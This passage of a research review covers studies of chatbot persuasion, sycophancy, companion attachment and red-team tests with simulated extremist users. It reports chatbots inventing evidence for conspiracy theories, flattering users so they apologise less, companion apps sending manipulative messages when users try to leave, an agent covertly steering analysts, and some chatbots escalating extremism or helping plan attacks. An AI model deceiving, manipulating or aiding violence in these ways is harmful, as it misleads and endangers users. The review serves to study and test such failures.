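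People who initially trusted AI more changed their minds more easily in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. The result for frequent users is mildly reassuring, though someone who often uses a chatbot for work may relate to it very differently from someone who confides in one.

### Chatbots that had to tell the truth

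The third study kept the ordinary GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of the promoting chatbot's claims that were false fell from 23 to 6 per cent. It raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the opposing chatbot still lowered belief by about 11. The researchers recruited this sample separately, so the comparison between studies is not randomised, and its participants were about ten years younger on average than those in the first two. But if a difference between the samples explained the smaller rise in belief, it would probably have changed the opposing chatbot's results too.

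Part of the fall came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it raised belief by nearly 8 points, about 64 per cent of its earlier effect. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out the context, which a safeguard that checks each claim separately would miss. For example, a chatbot arguing for chemtrails could truthfully mention that governments have carried out secret experiments on the public.

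The fourth study compared four newer models with their normal safety settings, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theories and had larger effects than GPT-4o: Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, it argued against it in about 62 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 16 per cent. Belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to GPT-5.2. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of instruction, but not all developers built in the same resistance.

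### AI against human persuaders

These studies had no human persuader for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. Among the human persuaders, ordinary online workers could earn a £10 bonus for being convincing, while more skilled persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the questions and prepared for about eight hours.

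| Human persuader | Change in attitude, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The changes are relative to a chat about a non-political subject. After training against the AI that had beaten them, debaters reached 9.7 points, still about 4 points behind the AI. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

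The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the trained debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed attitudes more. Accuracy mattered little, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

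These results fit the idea that a chatbot persuades people in the same way as other content. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments by about 12 points, but their sense of being understood by only 7. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or careful listening were no more successful than those who relied on facts. If rapport were the main source of persuasion in these conversations, we would expect the opposite of both findings.

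The participants and persuaders were strangers, however, and most conversations were over within 15 minutes. The Islamic State supporters whom Berger followed spent far longer on a target. The experiments therefore resemble a recruiter's first approach more than the relationship that may follow. They don't show whether people would give more weight to the same claims from someone they had trusted for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows.

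The effects of a single conversation also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Talking to a chatbot every day might renew the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### Comparing the sizes of the effects

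On paper, the conspiracy study found a far larger effect than the experiment on X. Its 13.6 points is equal to 1.19 SD, about ten times the 0.12 SD from switching on X's algorithm. Much of that ratio comes from how the researchers chose their participants. An effect in SDs is

effect in SDs = change in points ÷ SD of people's answers

so the SD in the conspiracy study was 13.6 ÷ 1.19, or about 11 points. It was this small because the researchers had excluded everyone who answered below 25 or above 75. In a group with more varied beliefs, the same change in points would be a smaller number of SDs.

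Another experiment suggests how much smaller. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. About a week after the assassination, they recruited 1,042 Americans who believed or half-believed a conspiracy theory about it. Half talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, a quarter read a list of 15 facts, and a quarter debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. Those who discussed the assassination became 7.46 points (0.29 SD) less likely to believe in a cover-up than those who debated cats and dogs.

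The SD on that question was therefore about 26 points, which would make the 13.6 points from the first conspiracy study about 0.5 SD. The Kirk study also asked people how confident they were in their own theory. The SD on that question was about 20 points, which would make the 13.6 points nearly 0.7 SD. There is no single correct figure, but either one lowers the ratio to the X experiment from ten to about four or six.

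The remaining gap is still hard to interpret, because the two experiments differ in most other respects.

| | X's algorithm | Chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Active X users with any political views | People unsure about the theory |
| What did it measure? | An index of many policy and news questions | One belief that the person had chosen |
| What was the system doing? | Ranking posts in its normal way | Trying to persuade, with permission to lie |
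| How long did it last? | About seven weeks of ordinary use | About five minutes |
| When did people answer? | At the end of the seven weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| What was the comparison? | People on the chronological feed | The person's own earlier answer |

Several of these differences favour the chatbot. It is easier to change one uncertain belief than a whole set of political opinions, and people answered straight after the conversation, before the effect could fade. Ordinary users also seldom meet a chatbot instructed to deceive them. But the conversation with the chatbot lasted only five minutes, whereas X's algorithm could introduce people to new accounts over seven weeks.

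The experiments by Liu and colleagues are a closer match in some ways, because they also concerned a single issue and tested people straight after a short session. Their largest effect from one-sided recommendations was equivalent to 5 points out of 100, among people who started as moderates. In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which did not select people for uncertainty, the AI moved participants about 13 points on policy questions. A chatbot that sets out to persuade someone therefore seems to have more immediate effect than a change in what a feed recommends. The attempt to persuade may matter as much as the conversation, since nobody had instructed the recommendation system to change anyone's mind.

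The Kirk study comes closer to testing conversation itself, because the chatbot and the list of facts used much the same information. The conversation reduced belief in the participant's own theory by about 6.5 points more than the list did. A similar experiment after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 found a difference of 5.6 points. However, everyone read the same list, while the chatbot could respond to each person's theory. We can't tell how much of the difference came from this tailoring and how much from the conversation itself. A static page written for each participant would have separated the two effects.

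### From belief to behaviour

Some of these experiments also measured what people did, or said they would do. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. A chatbot can change behaviour as well as opinion, at least when the action is cheap, easy and respectable. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more.

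In the fourth study by Costello and colleagues, people were more cautious about spreading a conspiracy theory than about believing one. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Conversations with Claude and Grok that promoted the theory raised the share who would post in favour of it by about 9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Conversations that opposed the theory lowered that share by 24 points across the four models, even though the promoting conversations with Claude and Grok had changed private belief at least as much. Participants may have worried about their reputations. That worry would restrain someone who posts under their own name more than someone who writes only to a chatbot.

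Neither feeds nor conversations have had a measurable effect on support for political violence. Stray and colleagues found none after showing people less hostile feeds for six months. In the Kirk study, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked participants four questions about whether members of their own party could justifiably use violence, threaten the other side's leaders or frighten its supporters online. Support, which is a belief rather than a behaviour, averaged 12.1 out of 100 among people who had discussed the assassination with the chatbot and 12.0 among those who had talked about pets.

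The result doesn't show that conspiracy beliefs are unrelated to support for violence, because average support was already so low that the chatbot had little room to reduce it. A chatbot that argued for the conspiracy theories, rather than against them as this one did, could raise support even if this one could not lower it, but testing this would risk making people more willing to accept violence. An average can also hide a change in one person. If one of the 530 people assigned to discuss the assassination had gone from no support for violence to complete support, the group's average would have risen by less than 0.2 points.

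## Experiments on agreeable chatbots, attachment and long use

The recruiter comparison predicts that people will give an argument more weight when it comes from a chatbot they like, trust or have used for weeks. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by making chatbots more agreeable or warmer, and by having people use them for up to eight weeks.

### Agreement and political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views and challenge another's, and gave it no instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about dogs and cats. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and newer models including Claude and Gemini (Hedrih,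 *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 2026).

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made views 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity. The agreeable chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain. These changes are small compared with the roughly 13 points by which AI persuaders moved people on British policy questions, although extremity and agreement with a policy aren't quite the same measure.

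The third experiment separated the effect of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from the effect of its validation. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only affirmed or challenged the participant. Among those that supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable ones did. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but it was the one-sided information that changed people's views. We would expect this result if chatbots influence people as content does, at least in a first conversation.

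One-sided facts could mislead even a user who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a problem of biased sampling, in which the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory rather than examples that are typical of the world. By Bayes' rule, evidence should change someone's confidence in a belief as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the belief is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

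Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that his colleagues are plotting against him, and a chatbot mentions three separate facts, each twice as likely if the plot is real. His odds rise from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. That increase would be justified if the chatbot had chosen the facts without regard to his suspicion. If it looked for facts that fit his suspicion, it could probably have found three whether or not the plot was real, so he should hardly have changed his mind. In the accompanying experiment, people's confidence in their own theories rose by 5.4 points (0.24 SD) over three rounds with an ordinary GPT model.

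Users may not notice the selection. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and preferred talking to the agreeable ones. A long relationship could make this worse if users assume that a familiar chatbot is honest with them, but these experiments were too short for anyone to form one.

It also isn't settled that agreement hardens political opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment that used a chatbot to try to strengthen or weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. Attempts to weaken these views reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. People may already know most of the arguments for their own side, which would leave an agreeable chatbot with little to add.

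### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels with friends, relatives and colleagues. They first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of conflicts taken from a Reddit forum, all of them cases where forum members had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong.

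Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a scale of 1 to 7, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

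The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite rather than from the sycophantic one making them more stubborn. The effect is still larger than the one on political extremity. Someone describing a quarrel usually knows far more about it than the adviser, and the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

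Two of the experiments come close to testing whether the source matters as well as the words. In one, participants read a reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. In the other, all participants read machine-written replies, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written theirs. Those told this trusted the source more, rated the advice more highly and were keener to return. But neither the warm style nor the human label changed how much the reply affected participants' judgement of the conflict.

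So people can like an adviser more without giving its advice more weight. This counts only mildly against the recruiter comparison, because a label on one message from a stranger is a poor test of what months of confiding would do. Sycophancy also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, which is one sign that the source matters. But the researchers did not assign that impression at random, so people may have called the adviser objective because they found its advice convincing.

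### What weeks of use do to users

People who confide in a chatbot do so repeatedly, and the effects may build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. They wiped the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbots couldn't remember earlier ones.

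Even so, people felt more and more understood, especially by the sycophantic chatbot. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). But they spent just as much time with other people, so three weeks of use did not isolate them. Unlike a recruiter, though, these chatbots had no instructions to turn people against their friends.

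The sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their own perspectives than the neutral one did. Over the three weeks, people's sense of being understood grew, but their certainty did not. They also reported a stronger intention to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, so we can't rule out that the relationship influenced them, but the trial did not measure what they actually did. In a separate test, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

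Researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied attachment in more detail. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), they altered the warmth of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

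altered activations = original activations + λv

Here v is a pattern linked to seeking a relationship with the user, and λ sets how much of it to add. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it joked and claimed to have emotions and experiences of its own. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot could access earlier conversations.

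| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 SD |
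| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking a chatbot from wanting it. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period. About 23 per cent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 users. The effects were strongest at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3.

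The users' attachment brought them no measurable benefit. It didn't make them lonelier either, although the comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, not with having no chatbot. The effects on attachment were modest, as we might expect from ten minutes a day with an assigned chatbot. People who choose a companion and talk to it for hours probably differ from these volunteers in how attached they become and why they started.

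Memory mattered less than the comparison with recruiters suggests. Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory had little effect on most measures of attachment. This may be partly because the warm versions seemed personal even without memory. Recruiters also use what a target has confided to choose their arguments, and the trial was not designed to test whether memory helps a chatbot do the same.

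Belief in AI consciousness is the only belief about the world that repeated use seems to have changed. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once, and a month later the warm versions had no detectable effect on their belief, though the effect of a single conversation might have faded by then. The daily users had also spent a month hearing the warm versions talk about their own feelings, which is weak evidence that they are conscious. Repetition could therefore explain the result even if the relationship contributed nothing.

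A general-purpose chatbot can also become a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions used a generic chatbot for a month, and from the third week they responded to it much as they did to their own companions. Their past experience strongly affected how they saw the new chatbot, so newcomers might take longer. Companies can also prolong use without making users like the product more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps often produce manipulative messages when a user tries to leave, and that these messages keep people talking partly by making them curious or annoyed. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to influence someone, but a user who struggles to stop using the app may still ignore any political views it expresses.

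### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test of gradual influence found very little of it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

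Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of persuasive AI to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a chatbot steadily shifts its users' opinions during ordinary use. The experiment lasted twice as long as the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people used the chatbot for their own purposes, and the same study showed that open persuasion on the subject could work. Slow, hidden influence was about ten times weaker than open persuasion here, which counts against the view that it is more powerful than an argument.

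One explanation is that the subject seldom came up. If one person in ten had an exchange as persuasive as the open conversation, and nobody else changed their mind, the average effect would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly the effect the researchers found. This would still be reassuring for most people and most subjects, since few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, but less so for someone with an obsession, who may return to the same subject every night without being asked to.

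The covert chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas the fear about closed loops is that a chatbot will agree with them. The mixed results on agreement and political opinions give little reason to expect a much larger effect when a chatbot agrees, but the experiments on personal conflicts give some reason to expect one. Participants may also have answered before the effect of the open conversation had much time to fade.

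Hidden influence can also be strong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent that secretly leaned towards one of two defensible options at each step. The analysts chose the option it favoured in 86 per cent of analytical decisions, against the 50 per cent expected by chance, and more than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. These were technical choices the analysts had asked for help with, not political convictions. A user who asks a chatbot what to do about a grievance may fall between the two, with strong feelings about the problem but no settled plan.

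An attached user might respond differently from the participants in any of these studies. People who feel understood tell a chatbot more about themselves, which gives it more information to use, and they seem readier to act on its advice. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the warm style that increases attachment did not change judgements. In the study by Velez and colleagues, everyone who had the open conversation had already used the chatbot, so we can't tell whether the preceding weeks added anything to the 0.36 SD. No trial described here tested whether people believe the same argument more when it comes from a companion they are attached to than when it comes from a stranger.

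### Conversations without other people

A closed loop has no other people in it who might object, and one study indirectly examines the effect of their absence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared chatbot conversations with deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses policies in small groups and questions experts. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy and rules for chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned three-quarters of them to discuss one set of proposals with one of six AI models. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel.

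On average, the chatbots moved opinion in much the same directions as the polls had, which is in their favour because the polls are a respected way of finding out what people would think with more time and information. But the spread of opinion, measured as the standard deviation of answers on a scale of 0 to 10, rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after the conversations with chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly with the chatbots.

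The widening was small. If the standard deviation had been 3 points beforehand, it would have risen to about 3.1. The difference between people who discussed policy with a chatbot and those who discussed travel was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so some or all of the widening may not have come from the conversations. The evidence that group deliberation narrows opinion is better than the evidence that chatbots widen it.

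Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they did not test this. The polls also had briefings, experts and much more structure, and took place in earlier years with different participants. An experiment could separate these influences by giving everyone the same briefing and then having them discuss it with a chatbot, one person who disagrees, or a group.

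If hearing from other people does explain the difference, it matters who those people are. The polls brought together people who disagreed, whereas most people on a forum such as Stormfront support the same cause. Talking to a chatbot alone could therefore be worse than talking to a mixed group but better than talking to a group of extremists.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the recruiter comparison would hold the argument constant and vary the relationship. All participants would use a warm chatbot with a memory for two months. The researchers would then randomly divide them into three groups and try to change their minds about something unrelated to AI. One group would get the argument from the familiar chatbot, another from a new chatbot with the same instructions and the same notes about the user, and the third from a page written for each person from those notes. The difference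 in persuasion between the two chatbots would show what the relationship adds, and the difference between the new chatbot and the page would show what conversation adds.

Such a trial would be feasible. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in SDs. If the relationship added a third to the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation, d would be 0.12 and each group would need about 1,100 people. Detecting an extra 0.05 SD would take about 6,400 in each. The harder problem is that two months with an assigned chatbot may not produce the attachment that worries people. Researchers could instead recruit people who already have companions, and randomise whether their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot presents the argument. That would need the help of the companies that run the apps.

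Such an experiment would also exploit a relationship that matters to the participant. In a 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues say they kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims about conspiracies within minutes, but a study of lasting change would have to leave a new belief in place for weeks. An ethics committee would also be most likely to exclude the lonely or aggrieved users who might be most affected.

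Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing whether a companion chatbot is better than an unfamiliar one at talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. If trust makes arguments more persuasive, it should do so for accurate arguments too. Researchers could also measure a small, harmless behaviour, such as donating, but could not ethically test whether a trusted chatbot makes anyone more likely to commit violence.

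## Tests of chatbots with simulated extremist users

Researchers can avoid most of these ethical problems by playing the user themselves. A tester can tell a chatbot that migrants are destroying the country, or ask what to do about it, without making a real person more extreme. But researchers don't learn from this how a real person would react.

The tests are still relevant to comparing chatbots with recruiters, because if a chatbot promotes a cause or suggests actions, this should be visible in its replies.

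### ISD's test of ten chatbots

In July 2026 Dukić and colleagues published a test they ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute. It covered six mainstream general-purpose chatbots, three companion chatbots and Gab's chatbot, Arya. The simulated user talked about antisemitism, misogyny or anti-migrant hate. The test had three phases. In "extremism priming" the user was curious or aggrieved but not yet an extremist, in "reinforcement" the user already held extremist beliefs, and in "behavioural escalation" the user wanted to act on them.

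Two analysts each held a separate conversation of ten prompts for every combination:

10 chatbots × 3 themes × 3 phases × 2 analysts = 180 conversations

The tests produced 1,800 replies. The first two prompts were fixed. In the priming phase on misogyny, for example, the user asked why women get all the breaks and then suggested that this harms men. After that, the analysts had a guide but could write their own prompts. Both analysts classified every reply and scored its risk from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements. A reply scored 1 if it was neutral or clearly discouraged harm, 3 if it partly validated a harmful view or missed a chance to interrupt it, and 5 if it endorsed or facilitated harm. "Higher-risk" replies scored 4 or more.

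| Chatbot | Average risk | Uncritical validation | Higher-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 16% | 162 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | 48.9% | 22 |
| Replika | 2.2 | 42.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | 23.9% | 14 |
| Meta AI (LLaMA) | 1.8 | 19.4% | 3 |
| Character.ai | 1.6 | 20.6% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 | 3.3–7.2% | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 3.3–7.2% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | 3.3–7.2% | 2 |
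| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 3.3–7.2% | 0 |

Arya did far worse than the other chatbots tested. About three-quarters of its replies actively encouraged or escalated extremist views, often by adding conspiracy theories that the user hadn't mentioned. The share reached 97 per cent in the priming phase, when the user had expressed only curiosity or a grievance. Arya therefore behaved much more like a recruiter with a fixed cause than like a chatbot that repeats the user's own views. Users still have to choose Arya, but that became easier in February 2026, when Gab's AI app entered Apple's and Google's app stores.

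Among the nine mainstream chatbots, 54 of 1,620 replies, or one in 30, were higher-risk. More than half of the replies actively challenged the user, and about a fifth validated the user's claims uncritically. Users read whole conversations, however, and from the counts for each chatbot we calculate that between 6 and 31 per cent of the 162 mainstream conversations contained at least one higher-risk reply, depending on how much these replies clustered in the same conversations.

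Companions had an average risk of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the mainstream general-purpose chatbots, and produced 33 of the 54 higher-risk replies. But 22 of the 33 came from Nomi, and Character.ai had a lower average than Gemini or Meta AI. Dukić and colleagues also set up the companion characters as friends who were "edgy", "judgement-free" and unafraid to speak the truth. Users can create such characters too, so the test isn't unrealistic, but these instructions may explain some of the gap in risk.

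The sample was also smaller than 1,800 replies suggests, because replies in the same conversation tend to resemble one another. A standard adjustment is

effective number of replies = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of replies, m is the number in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between replies in the same conversation. If ρ were 0.3 (an invented figure), the 180 replies from one chatbot would tell us about as much as 49 independent ones. That is plenty to separate Arya from Claude, but not to rank ChatGPT against DeepSeek.

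### Warmth without endorsement

Dukić and colleagues recorded emotional validation separately from uncritical validation, and the two often did not go together. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings in 43.3 per cent of its replies, one of the highest rates in the study, but it never encouraged or escalated extremist views and gave no higher-risk replies. Nomi acknowledged feelings in only 15.6 per cent of replies but affirmed the user's claims without challenge in nearly half. Character.ai offered emotional validation about as often as ChatGPT, but uncritical validation much more often.

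Across all ten chatbots, 38.8 per cent of rebuttals and 4.3 per cent of escalating replies validated the user's feelings. The figure for escalating replies is low mostly because Arya seldom acknowledged feelings. Even so, a chatbot can evidently tell a man that his divorce sounds painful and still dispute his claim that feminists control the courts.

The measure counted a reply as warm only if it acknowledged a feeling, but a chatbot can also seem warm by joking, using casual language or asking about the user's day. The companions did more of this, often ending their replies with a question, so the 15.6 per cent figure may understate how friendly Nomi seemed.

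Companions' replies averaged 61 words, compared with 393 for general-purpose chatbots. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost much of its advantage over human persuaders when it had to write less and so made fewer factual claims. A short endorsement from Nomi may therefore have less effect than its risk score implies if chatbots influence people as content does. But if they influence people as recruiters do, "you're right" from a trusted companion could be enough. We can't tell from the risk score which of these is true.

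### What the higher-risk replies contained

Of the 216 higher-risk replies, 56 per cent introduced or confirmed a conspiracy theory, such as the "Great Replacement", which holds that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with migrants. Dukić and colleagues report that no chatbot encouraged violence and that nearly all pushed back when the user raised it, and even Arya recommended legal means.

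Arya produced 104 of the 121 replies with conspiracy theories, though. Among the mainstream chatbots, conspiracy theories tied with encouragement of political action, with 17 replies each in the breakdown by theme. Political action here included lawful activities like protesting or supporting a fringe candidate. Whether encouraging these activities is harmful depends on the cause, and they are far less serious than an attack.

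The chatbots seldom urged violence directly, but they didn't always reject it clearly. Nine replies from mainstream chatbots were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome, all in conversations where the user wanted to act. Another 29 replies, 26 of them from Arya, encouraged the user to prepare for armed conflict or form vigilante groups.

Nine mainstream replies counted as "recruitment", which meant directing the user to fringe or extremist groups or encouraging them to start one. Eight of the nine were about misogyny. In these conversations, chatbots suggested communities such as Men Going Their Own Way, whose members avoid relationships with women, and influencers such as Andrew Tate. A chatbot that does this directs users to forums or feeds, which could then radicalise them further.

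The study's text reports 48 escalating replies from mainstream chatbots, but its tables by theme and by phase each add up to 25. The smaller number is probably right, because the study reports 163 escalating replies in total and its percentages imply that 138 came from Arya. That leaves 25, or about 1.5 per cent of mainstream replies.

### Why risk rose during conversations

The average risk score among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 on the first reply to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points, Replika's by 0.8, DeepSeek's by 0.5, ChatGPT's and Meta AI's by 0.3 each, and Grok's by 0.1. Claude's did not change. Nomi and Replika together accounted for about half of the overall rise. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim at the start but had adopted it by the end.

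Dukić and colleagues suggest that early cautions lose their influence as a conversation gets longer, or that developers train chatbots in ways that reward agreement. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had told the analysts to write their own prompts to "better stress test" a chatbot when they noticed validation, harmful framing or inconsistent reasoning. A chatbot whose fourth reply showed one of these problems may therefore have faced a harder fifth prompt than one whose reply didn't. The analysts' persistence could explain some of the rise and some of the difference between Nomi and Claude.

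Researchers could check whether the tenth prompt alone produced the risky reply by sending it to the same chatbot in a fresh conversation. If the new reply were just as risky, the prompt would explain the result. If it were safer, the earlier conversation must have weakened the safeguards. Real users may also press a chatbot that begins to agree with them, so the analysts' method is a reasonable way to find failures, but it is less suited to measuring how quickly ordinary conversations deteriorate.

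The researchers had expected stronger pushback as the user came closer to acting, but average risk was 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in the reinforcement phase and 1.7 in the behavioural escalation phase. Each phase was a separate conversation, so the study did not test how a chatbot responds as one user moves through all three. The sample opening prompts for the last phase asked about "real action" or "concrete steps" and did not mention weapons or killing. A chatbot could reasonably treat some of these as questions about politics, so the result is weak evidence of how it would respond to an explicit threat.

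Developers have since released newer models than several of those in the test, so the ranking may already be out of date. We also don't know how often real users start conversations like these. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 resembles the test. If each of those had ten replies, and the same one in 30 replies were higher-risk, the service would produce about 3,300 higher-risk replies a day. All of these inputs except the rate are invented, but they show how a small share of replies could be a large number of them. Estimating how many people became more extreme would take a different kind of evidence.

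### Testing help with an attack

*Killer Apps*, by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how chatbots respond to users who already seem to want violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The user gave signs of extremist or violent intent, then asked practical questions about targets and weapons. Gizmodo counts 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot, and describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour.

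Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100 per cent of its replies and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent of replies. Character.ai encouraged violence in seven cases, a more direct failure than any that Dukić and colleagues report. Kaun (2026), who presented the findings for the Center, says Claude's performance proves that effective safeguards are technically possible.

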